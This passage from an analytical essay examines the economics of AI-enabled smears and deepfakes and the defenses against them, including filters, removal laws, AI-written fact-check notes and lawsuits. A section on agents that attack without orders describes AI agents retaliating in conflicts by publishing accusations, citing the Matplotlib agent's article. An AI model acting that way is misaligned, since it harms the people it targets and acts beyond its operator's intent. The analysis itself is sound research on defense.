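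But the company has to screen everyone's texts, and smears are presumably rare. If one text in 100,000 is a smear, screening costs $94 per smear. A filter that wrongly flags one innocent text in 1,000 also raises about 100 false alarms for each smear. If smears become ten times as common, the screening bill stays the same and the cost per smear falls to $9.40. Developers are therefore well placed to handle more attacks, as long as the attacks pass through their systems and the filter can recognize them. Filters often can't recognize a smear, because an invented accusation can look just like an honest complaint.

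Monitoring can also help investigators find a user. Techdirt reports that people have been arrested for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases partly because X reported them.

None of these defenses apply to an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) tested ten nudification sites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, with a realistic AI-generated photo. None rejected the photo because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two nudification sites sent users' photos to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test can't prove that the sites would accept a photo of a real person, but their main safeguard seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent.

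### Removal by platforms

Platforms have not become better at removing fake accounts. In tests by Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk and their predecessors, the share of fake accounts that disappeared within four weeks fell from 25% in 2021 to 16% in 2022 and 15% in 2024. The lowest wholesale price of a fake X account fell by more than three quarters between the last two tests. The researchers had expected the EU's new platform rules to help, but saw little sign that they had.

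Removing images can be much more efficient. A platform can compute a hash, a short code derived from an image's contents, and block later uploads that match it, so one decision can stop many copies. The National Law Review notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recommends hashing for intimate images that a platform has already removed. Hashing does much less against images that are generated separately, because each has its own hash. It is also little use against written accusations, which a model can keep rewording.

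The volume of new images can overwhelm case-by-case removal. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a rate of over 6,700 images an hour for Grok, or more than 320,000 in 48 hours. If each image takes 30 seconds to review, keeping up requires 56 reviewers on duty at all times. X restricted the tool, and although some images still got through, the number fell without anyone having to judge each one.

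### The Take It Down Act

The 48-hour figure comes from the Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), platforms that host users' content must also remove such an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost the platform $53,088.

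The FTC (2026) began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints. A victim has to find the image, ask the platform to remove it and wait 48 hours. If the platform hasn't removed the image or responded by then, the victim can file a complaint, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC has also sent warning letters, threatening penalties, to 12 companies that offer nudification tools and apparently gave victims no way to request removal. No lawsuit over the removal duty seems to have followed by early December.

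The duty works best against companies that have something to lose. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one website that apparently ignores copyright and Take It Down requests, and another that generally complies with removal requests. The study appeared in February, before the FTC could enforce the duty, so it can't show whether fines change such sites' behavior. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that create these images, concludes that platform action can work but isn't enough unless providers coordinate.

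Pages can also stay in search results after their site is taken offline. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. The search found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that had been taken offline. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. That would clear thousands of pages at once, without a request from each victim.

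The Act doesn't help the accountant, because a false accusation of theft isn't an intimate image. Extending the 48-hour duty to accusations would be difficult because a reviewer can't tell from an accusation whether somebody kept a client's refund. With a picture, the reviewer can at least see whether it shows a naked person, although not whether that person consented.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

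Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned selling or using AI systems to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

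Closing one tool can prevent many attacks. The ten most visited nudification sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, an average of 630,000 each. But Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten from Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law. It also quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a past target of deepfakes, as saying that a ban is ineffective if nobody enforces it.

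One day is too short to judge enforcement. The Irish office that enforces the AI Act is only five months old, and many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep these tools off their services. Pressure on such companies may work faster than pursuing site owners, since Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. A useful test would be whether EU traffic to all such sites, including replacements under new names, is much lower in a few months.

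Bans on tools can also restrict lawful speech. Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for nudification apps, argues that the law is far too broad and that xAI has a good case.

### Corrections written by AI

A correction leaves the attack online but tells readers what is wrong with it. On X, volunteers propose short notes with sources, and X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes too.

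In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one of these programs for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The program was probably at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and by then a human note was often already collecting ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

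The program's most distinctive mistake was correcting things that didn't need it. Raters called its notes unnecessary in 37% of critical ratings, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Notes rated helpful may also be inaccurate, though in an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were judged entirely accurate.

X's own program works on a much larger scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program wrote 52% of all the notes X displayed in June 2026, and that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI programs joined. These figures come from the team that runs the system, but X publishes the underlying notes and ratings, so others can check them.

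The program is fast by the standards of fact-checking. When the program and someone else both proposed a note for a post, the program was first 60% of the time. But half the posts in its largest pool of candidates were already more than three hours old, and a note then has to collect ratings. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. If 60% of a post's reposts would happen before the note appears, a 46% cut in the rest prevents only about 18% of the total.

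Defense is now limited more by people's judgment than by the cost of writing refutations. For each note, Li and Bakker's program did a web search and wrote 36 words on average, which probably cost less than researching a target. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and only 29% of the ratings given to X's program go to notes that are displayed. Each displayed note therefore uses at least 34 ratings, including those given to notes that are never displayed. At 30 seconds per rating, that is at least 17 minutes of volunteers' time, compared with 29 minutes for each displayed note by the best human writers. AI has made this defense more efficient, but ten times as many notes would still need roughly ten times as many ratings.

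Ratings also depend on an audience. If one viewer in 1,000 rates notes, a post needs about 10,000 views to collect ten ratings. X deliberately excludes posts from its program if it expects too few people to see them. That makes sense if the aim is to correct what the public reads, but it rules out help for the target of an attack that only 20 people read. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer system in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions. This system still relies on volunteers, so it is unlikely to help with obscure posts either.

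Even with a large audience, a note about the accountant would have few sources to cite. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's test drew most often on Reuters and Wikipedia, and neither covers the refund. The best evidence is probably in the accountant's own files.

### Finding an attack and replying to it

The accountant has to know about an attack to answer it, and AI makes monitoring cheaper. If each check cost 35 cents, the low estimate for Chen and colleagues' research agent, an agent could search the web for the accountant's name every week for about $18 a year. That cost would hardly depend on the number of attacks. But the agent would miss anything sent privately, and it could confuse people who share a name.

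The search of the European Parliament shows another kind of error. For 37 members, the results pointed to material that might no longer exist, or that might never have existed because some sites use politicians' names just to attract visitors. Somebody has to check each result and decide whether it needs a response.

AI can also save the victim time by drafting a removal request to every site that hosts an attack, but the sites' owners still have to agree. If only 1% of them cooperate, as Jack Yan reported of individual bloggers, 100 requests lead to about one removal, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

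A model can write a polite denial in seconds, but a persuasive reply is hard to automate because it needs proof, such as the bank record of the refund. An accountant may not be free to publish that record because of client confidentiality. One good reply can still answer hundreds of posts that repeat the same accusation, in which case Brandolini's law doesn't hold even for one person acting alone, but an attacker can get around this by inventing a different accusation each time.

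### Suing over an attack

To win a defamation case, the accountant generally has to show that someone made a false and damaging factual claim to other people and was at least careless about whether it was true. A true story told misleadingly often doesn't meet these requirements. The accountant pays a lawyer long before receiving any damages, and each additional defendant adds to the lawyer's work.

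Some plaintiffs have sued AI companies over their models' false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had given a journalist a summary that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the summary, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show that he had suffered any loss. But a judge has let part of James Keene's case against Google proceed. An employer who believes a false answer about a job applicant could cause the kind of loss that Walters couldn't show, but the applicant would have to find out about the answer before suing.

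It is less clear how courts would treat an agent's operator. Someone who orders a smear is in much the same position as someone who hires a writer to produce one. The case is harder if the operator only left the agent unsupervised. The accountant could argue that the operator was careless to give an agent a blog and never read what it posted. That argument would be stronger if the operator learned of the attack and left it online, as the Matplotlib agent's operator did.

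*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general legal principles of this kind can handle AI, and that special laws written early tend to protect large companies and become outdated. This is a reasonable case for letting courts decide what operators owe their victims, but that approach doesn't help a victim who has nobody to sue.

### Attackers without a name

To identify an anonymous attacker, an American plaintiff usually has to ask a court to order the platform to hand over its records. Many courts first require some evidence that the claim is valid, to protect legitimate anonymous speech. The records may then lead only to a rented phone number and a foreign server. Suing the platform instead rarely works, because federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

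Anonymity weakens other defenses too. A banned user can easily return under a new name, and the accountant doesn't know whom to ask for a retraction. Victims may also pay for help they never receive. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company, alleging that it misled victims of sexual extortion into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the threats. Anonymity weakens filters, hashes and ranking changes much less, because they act on the material regardless of who made it.

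### Identifying agents and their operators

Some rules require only that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and deepfakes to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content must also carry a mark that software can read. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

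Such marks could help a platform rank or filter AI material in bulk, but they don't reveal who ran the system. They also may not make an attack less convincing. Some commenters sided with the Matplotlib agent even though its website identified it as an AI.

A stronger rule would give each agent an identifier linked to a person responsible for it. X already does something like this for AI programs that write notes. Each program needs an account with a verified email address and phone number, and must pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before it can publish. Programs whose notes do well can submit more, up to 500 a day. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published a note. X can enforce these requirements because it controls the only channel through which the programs can submit notes.

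An agent that posts through an ordinary account can pretend to be a person. To enforce a general registration rule, a platform would have to detect unregistered agents reliably or make everyone prove that they are human. Schroeder and colleagues warned that real-name rules could expose whistleblowers, and requiring everyone to prove they are human could do the same.

A compromise would let people and agents post under pseudonyms while an independent body held their real names and released them only on a court order. This would give the accountant someone to sue, but a data breach could expose every critic and whistleblower on the list. A rich company could also file a weak defamation claim just to find out who had complained about it, so the court would have to examine the evidence before releasing each name, which takes time. Attackers could still register stolen identities or post on sites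 outside the system.

Governments could instead make the companies that host agents liable when an operator can't be found. Hosts usually have payment records and can switch an agent off. But a host that has to pay for its customers' statements has good reason to turn away anyone controversial, and an operator can avoid hosts by running an open-weight model at home.

### Removal requests as weapons

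Faster removal helps victims, but also anyone who wants to silence a truthful critic. People were abusing removal requests before AI agents made them easy to write. In November 2023, Google sued a group for allegedly using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false copyright notices about more than 100,000 web addresses, to get competitors removed from Google's search results.

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove posts before checking whether the requests are valid. Refusing a valid request can cost a platform $53,088, while the Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith. If keeping a post online earns the platform one cent, refusing to remove it is profitable only if the chance of a fine is below about one in five million. Copyright law has a procedure that lets the person who posted the material object and get it restored, but the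 Act has no equivalent.

The damage stays limited as long as the duty covers only intimate images, because software can quickly reject a request about a page of text. A similar duty to remove accusations would be far more dangerous. A dishonest accountant could have an AI agent report every client's complaint as defamation, for about a cent each. The partner with a grudge could use the same method to get the honest accountant's reply removed.

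Platforms could charge for requests or limit how many each person can send, but victims of large campaigns need to send the most. They could also give priority to people whose earlier requests proved justified, much as X does with the programs that write notes. That would slow habitual abusers, but it wouldn't help platforms distinguish people reporting an attack for the first time from attackers using new accounts, since neither would have a record.

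## Comparing the growth of attacks and defenses

An attack done by hand might cost $200, with $100 going to research, $60 to production and $40 to delivery. These figures are illustrative, but research and production together equal about six and a half hours of work at $25 an hour. The working day the accountant spends on a reply also costs about $200. With AI, research falls to $3, in line with published costs, and production falls to 50 cents, which pays for dozens of drafts. If delivery still costs $40, the total is $43.50. The budget for one attack by hand now buys 4.6 attacks, and the reply costs 4.6 times as much as the attack.

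Cheaper models can't increase the number of attacks much further. Even if research and writing were free, each attack would cost $40 and the budget would buy five. Most of the one-time gain from cheap research and writing has therefore already happened, and another big increase would have to come from cheaper delivery. If delivery falls to $4, each attack will cost $7.50 and the budget will buy 27 times as many as when the work was done by hand.

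A fall from $40 to $4 is plausible on social media. The earlier estimate was 28 cents a post when people make the accounts look real, so $40 buys about 143 posts. If an agent does that work instead, each post costs 2.3 cents and the same 143 posts cost $3.29. The results are very different for other kinds of delivery.

| Delivery | Total by hand | Total with AI | Attacks for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
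| Private email or free blog, $0 | $160 | $3.50 | 46 times as many |
| Accounts that people maintain, $40 | $200 | $43.50 | 4.6 times |
| The same accounts, with an agent maintaining them, $4 | $200 (at the old $40) | $7.50 | 27 times |
| Article on a pay-to-publish site, $1,700 | $1,860 | $1,703.50 | 1.1 times |

The private email is the most worrying of these, because it gets the largest saving and goes straight to a decision-maker.

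Attackers may also keep the savings instead of attacking more people. Economists describe this choice with an elasticity, ε:

attacks now / attacks before = (old cost / new cost)^ε

If the elasticity ε is 1, attackers spend the same total as before and make 4.6 times as many attacks at $43.50 each. If ε is 0.5, they make only 2.1 times as many, and if it is 2, they make 21 times as many. Elasticity is close to zero for the accountant's former partner, who has only one enemy, and very high for an extortionist who makes a profit on every threat. A tenfold rise in attacks would need an ε of about 1.5 if delivery costs $40, but only 0.7 if it costs $4.

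### From more attacks to more harm

Suppose attackers deliver ten times as many attacks, and that a fifth of today's harm comes through decision-makers and the rest through wide audiences. If wide audiences give accusations a fixed amount of attention, the attacks split that attention, and the harm through wide audiences stays at 0.8 of today's total. The harm through decision-makers grows in proportion to the number of attacks, from 0.2 to 2. Total harm is then 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 times today's.

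Both the fifth and the fixed attention are guesses. To vary them, let k be the growth in attacks, s the share of harm that comes through decision-makers, and β a number that describes how much a wide audience's attention to accusations grows. Harm then becomes

(1 − s) · k^β + s · k

times today's level. With β = 0, attention is fixed. With β = 1, it grows as fast as the attacks do. For ten times as many attacks, the result is:

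| Share of harm through decision-makers | Fixed attention (β = 0) | Some growth (β = 0.5) | Growth in proportion (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 8.6 | 10 |

The assumption about attention affects the result most. If attention grows in proportion to the number of attacks, harm rises tenfold regardless of decision-makers' share of it. How wide audiences behave makes little difference only when decision-makers already account for most of the harm.

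The attention objection doesn't need to assume that readers give accusations a fixed amount of attention. That amount can grow, because new attacks can take views from ordinary posts. Attackers can also move on to new readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reports that Storm-1516, the Russian operation also called CopyCop, is increasingly targeting France and Germany instead of the United States. If its stories now reach French and German readers, they aren't competing for the attention of the Americans it used to target.

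But Storm-1516 writes about presidents and wars, which people already want to read about. Strangers have little interest in a private person such as an accountant, so the harm done through wide audiences might barely grow for private people even if total attention to accusations is flexible. The left-hand column is probably closer to the truth for them, and the right-hand column for celebrities and politicians.

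The decision-makers' part of the harm may not grow tenfold either. If half of the new attacks hit people who are already under attack, and do no harm beyond that of the first accusation, that part grows by a factor of 5.5 and total harm by a factor of 1.9. The harm would be smaller still if readers discounted the accusations, though this would help less with employers who act on weak suspicions.

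In the original example, defenders who want to keep harm constant must reduce the decision-makers' part from 2 to 0.2, which means stopping 90% of the attacks sent to decision-makers that now get through. If attacks grow k times and wide audiences' attention stays fixed, the required share is 1 − 1/k, whatever the value of s. It is 78% if attacks grow 4.6 times and 96% if they grow 27 times. A spam filter that lets half of these attacks through today would have to let through only 5% to offset a tenfold rise.

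If attention isn't fixed, even a perfect defense of decision-makers isn't enough. In the middle column, with a share of 20%, the harm from wide audiences alone is 2.5 times today's total harm.

### When growth on both sides favors defense

Defenders will also have better tools and may spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments in the same proportion. In their models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws, this growth helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

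The software model is the simpler of the two. A system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

A · (N − D) / N

for A and D up to N. With ten flaws, the attacker gets 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, and 2.5 if each finds five. If each finds nine, the number is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has found nearly everything, and the attacker's extra effort is wasted.

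Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. First, a fully defended point is safe. Second, defenders who invest enough can fully defend every point. Third, attackers can find weak points until defenders have invested that much. Fourth, the whole attack does real damage if it succeeds anywhere, but almost none if it fails everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other social engineering to future work, so applying the conditions to reputational attacks goes beyond what they showed.

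Attackers can easily find weak points, because they need only one employer who believes whatever turns up in a search. The condition about overall success also mostly holds, except in extortion, where the victim can lose money even if no one else reads the material.

The condition that full defense makes a point safe is doubtful. The accountant can publish an excellent reply and still miss out on a job because the employer rejects anyone it thinks has more than a 2% chance of being a thief.

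Defenders will never cover every possible accusation, because an attacker can always invent another, whereas a system has a finite number of flaws. The prospects are better for covering the places where decision-makers find accusations, because a few search engines and AI assistants handle a large share of the searches. Private messages are harder to cover, since defenders would have to reach each recipient separately.

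Attacks on reputations may have more in common with missile attacks, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think probably favor the attacker at any scale. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. It has to aim at each incoming missile, and some interceptors miss. If A missiles face D interceptors, each with a chance P of hitting, and a missile that gets through strikes the ship with probability Q, the expected number of strikes is

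Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

When both sides grow in proportion, D/A stays the same and the number of strikes rises with A.

Human review of accusations works in much the same way. If 100 attacks each get two checks, and each check catches half of the attacks that reach it, 25 get through. With 1,000 attacks and 2,000 checks, 250 get through. Getting back to 25 would take about 5.3 checks per attack, or 5,300 in total, which is 27 times the original 200. Automated filters do much better because each one examines every attack. As with the layers of defense in Lohn's model, a few more independent filters can cancel a tenfold rise in attacks. Real filters may miss the same attacks, though, and an accusation that looks like an honest complaint could get past all of them.

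The success of a defense depends on speed as well as the number of attacks. In Lohn's model, if defenders' detection slows slightly relative to how fast attackers get past defenses, the effect is the same as an exponential rise in the number of attacks. Defenders can often regain time, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account. An employer can similarly wait a day and ask the accountant for an explanation, but the accountant can't make the employer do so.

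Defenders also have to be willing to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory to companies' computer security and points out that the later advantage for defenders depends on companies investing in defense. A company that neglects its own network suffers for it, but a search engine that ranks a smear first loses very little. The victim, such as an accountant who loses clients, can't pay for the search engine to have a better filter.

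Better models may not help defenders much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a technology approaches a performance ceiling, defenders can't count on having a more capable version than attackers have. Models are probably already close to that ceiling at writing smears, since those from 2024 could pass as human writers. They have much more room to improve at recognizing false accusations, but even a stronger model can't check a bank record that only the accountant has.

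Many of the tools also work for both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defense can speed up offense too, sometimes with unpredictable effects on the balance between them. An agent that searches the web for attacks on the accountant can just as easily compile a file on them for an attacker. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders gain when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. An accountant who runs a research agent on their own name will probably find much of what an attacker would. They can then take down an old post or prepare an explanation, though neither helps against a made-up accusation of theft.

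*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the overall balance between harmful and protective uses of AI as unclear and often contentious. For reputational attacks, the theory implies that defenders can catch up where one filter or decision protects many people but fall behind where someone has to judge each accusation separately.

### Agents that attack without orders

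The budget calculation doesn't apply to misaligned agents, because nobody decides to pay for their attacks. A better starting point is

attacks per year = agents × conflicts per agent per year × rate of retaliation

If ten million agents each have one conflict a month, and one conflict in a million leads to retaliation, there will be 10,000,000 × 12 / 1,000,000 = 120 attacks a year. Falling prices affect this number only if they lead people to run more agents or supervise them less.

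The ten million must count only agents that run unattended and have somewhere to publish. Reported numbers of agents can include idle accounts, many agents with one owner, and agents that can't post anything. They can even include people, who may have produced more than half of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If only 100,000 agents meet both conditions, the same rates give 1.2 attacks a year.

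That is closer to the known record for 2026, which includes the Matplotlib article and the milder complaints from the agent that Wikipedia banned. But 120 attacks would also be consistent with that record if people noticed, recognized and reported only about one in a hundred. A few known cases aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

The rate at which agents retaliate is the hardest number to estimate. If a developer puts an agent through 1,000 simulated conflicts and it never retaliates, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 120 million conflicts a year would lead to about 360,000 attacks. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need to run about three million conflicts without a retaliation, and these would have to resemble those agents face in real use.

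Agents that run on the same model also share its faults. An update that raised the attack rate from one in a million to one in 10,000 would turn 120 attacks a year into 12,000, even if no one's budget or intentions changed. A fix could bring the number down just as fast, because a developer can correct every agent that uses its hosted model at once. In that respect, misaligned agents are easier to defend against than people. But the fix wouldn't reach old copies of an open-weight model.

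### What the counts can show

The most dramatic trend figure comes from NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, whose original headline reported that the Russian tactic of publishing fake reports under the names of real news outlets had "surged by 850 percent" in a year. NewsGuard counted 44 of these reports in the first half of 2025 and 421 in the first half of 2026. Boursorama's *Euronews, Libération, AFP* (2026) reported this to French readers as a tenfold rise.

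NewsGuard later dropped the 850% headline. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), an editor's note in the full report says the figure may overstate the increase because NewsGuard's 2025 searches "were not as rigorous" as those in 2026.

A count like this equals the true number of fakes multiplied by the share that searchers find. If NewsGuard found 20% of the fakes in early 2025 and 60% in early 2026, the true number rose from 220 to about 700, a factor of 3.2. If the true number did not rise at all, NewsGuard's searches must have become almost ten times as effective. Even an improvement that large is possible, because there were many more fakes to find. Novaknown reports that Matryoshka, one of the three campaigns involved, posts around a dozen fake videos a day, or about 2,200 in six months. That is five times NewsGuard's count for all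 three campaigns, though some of the videos may not imitate news outlets. The true number probably rose, but by an unknown amount.

Only some of these fakes are reputational attacks. One, a fake Euronews program with an AI-generated voice, claimed that $11 million had gone to President Zelenskyy's parents and drew millions of views. Other fakes were about groups, such as a false story that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted in France. All of them came from Kremlin-linked campaigns, so even an accurate trend would show little about how often private people are attacked.

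The EU's diplomatic service tracks foreign information manipulation, a broader category than personalized reputational attacks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the service recorded 540 incidents in 2025, and that 27% of them, or about 146, involved AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video. The 540 incidents involved roughly 10,500 channels and websites, an average of 19 each, so one incident can include many posts. A single year's count gives no growth rate. If the AI share rises next year, it could be because operators switched tools, as DCWeekly did, without attacking more often.

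Incident databases have a similar problem, because they count reports rather than attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-written attacks every year. In the first year, victims notice 10% of them, recognize AI in 20% of those, and report half of the ones they recognize, which makes 10 reports. After a famous case, they notice 15%, recognize AI in 40% of those, and still report half. The database then receives 30 reports, three times as many, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. Reports can also fall without any drop in attacks, if better writing makes AI harder to recognize.

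The count of Grok's images is more convincing evidence of growth because it came from one account's posts rather than victims' reports, but it covered only one type of attack on one platform over a few weeks.

Harassment surveys ask people directly, so they don't depend on anyone filing a report. But they usually count the people harassed, not the attacks, so someone with fifty attackers counts the same as someone with one. When a survey asks whether a person has ever been harassed, changes in the past year also show up slowly in the results. Respondents can't mention a smear they never heard about, and they often can't tell whether AI wrote the ones they did see.

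Small surveys can also miss substantial growth. If the share of people who suffered an attack in the past year doubled from 1% to 2%, two surveys of 1,000 people each would find about 10 victims and then about 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Surveys of that size would clearly detect a tenfold rise, from 10 victims to 100.
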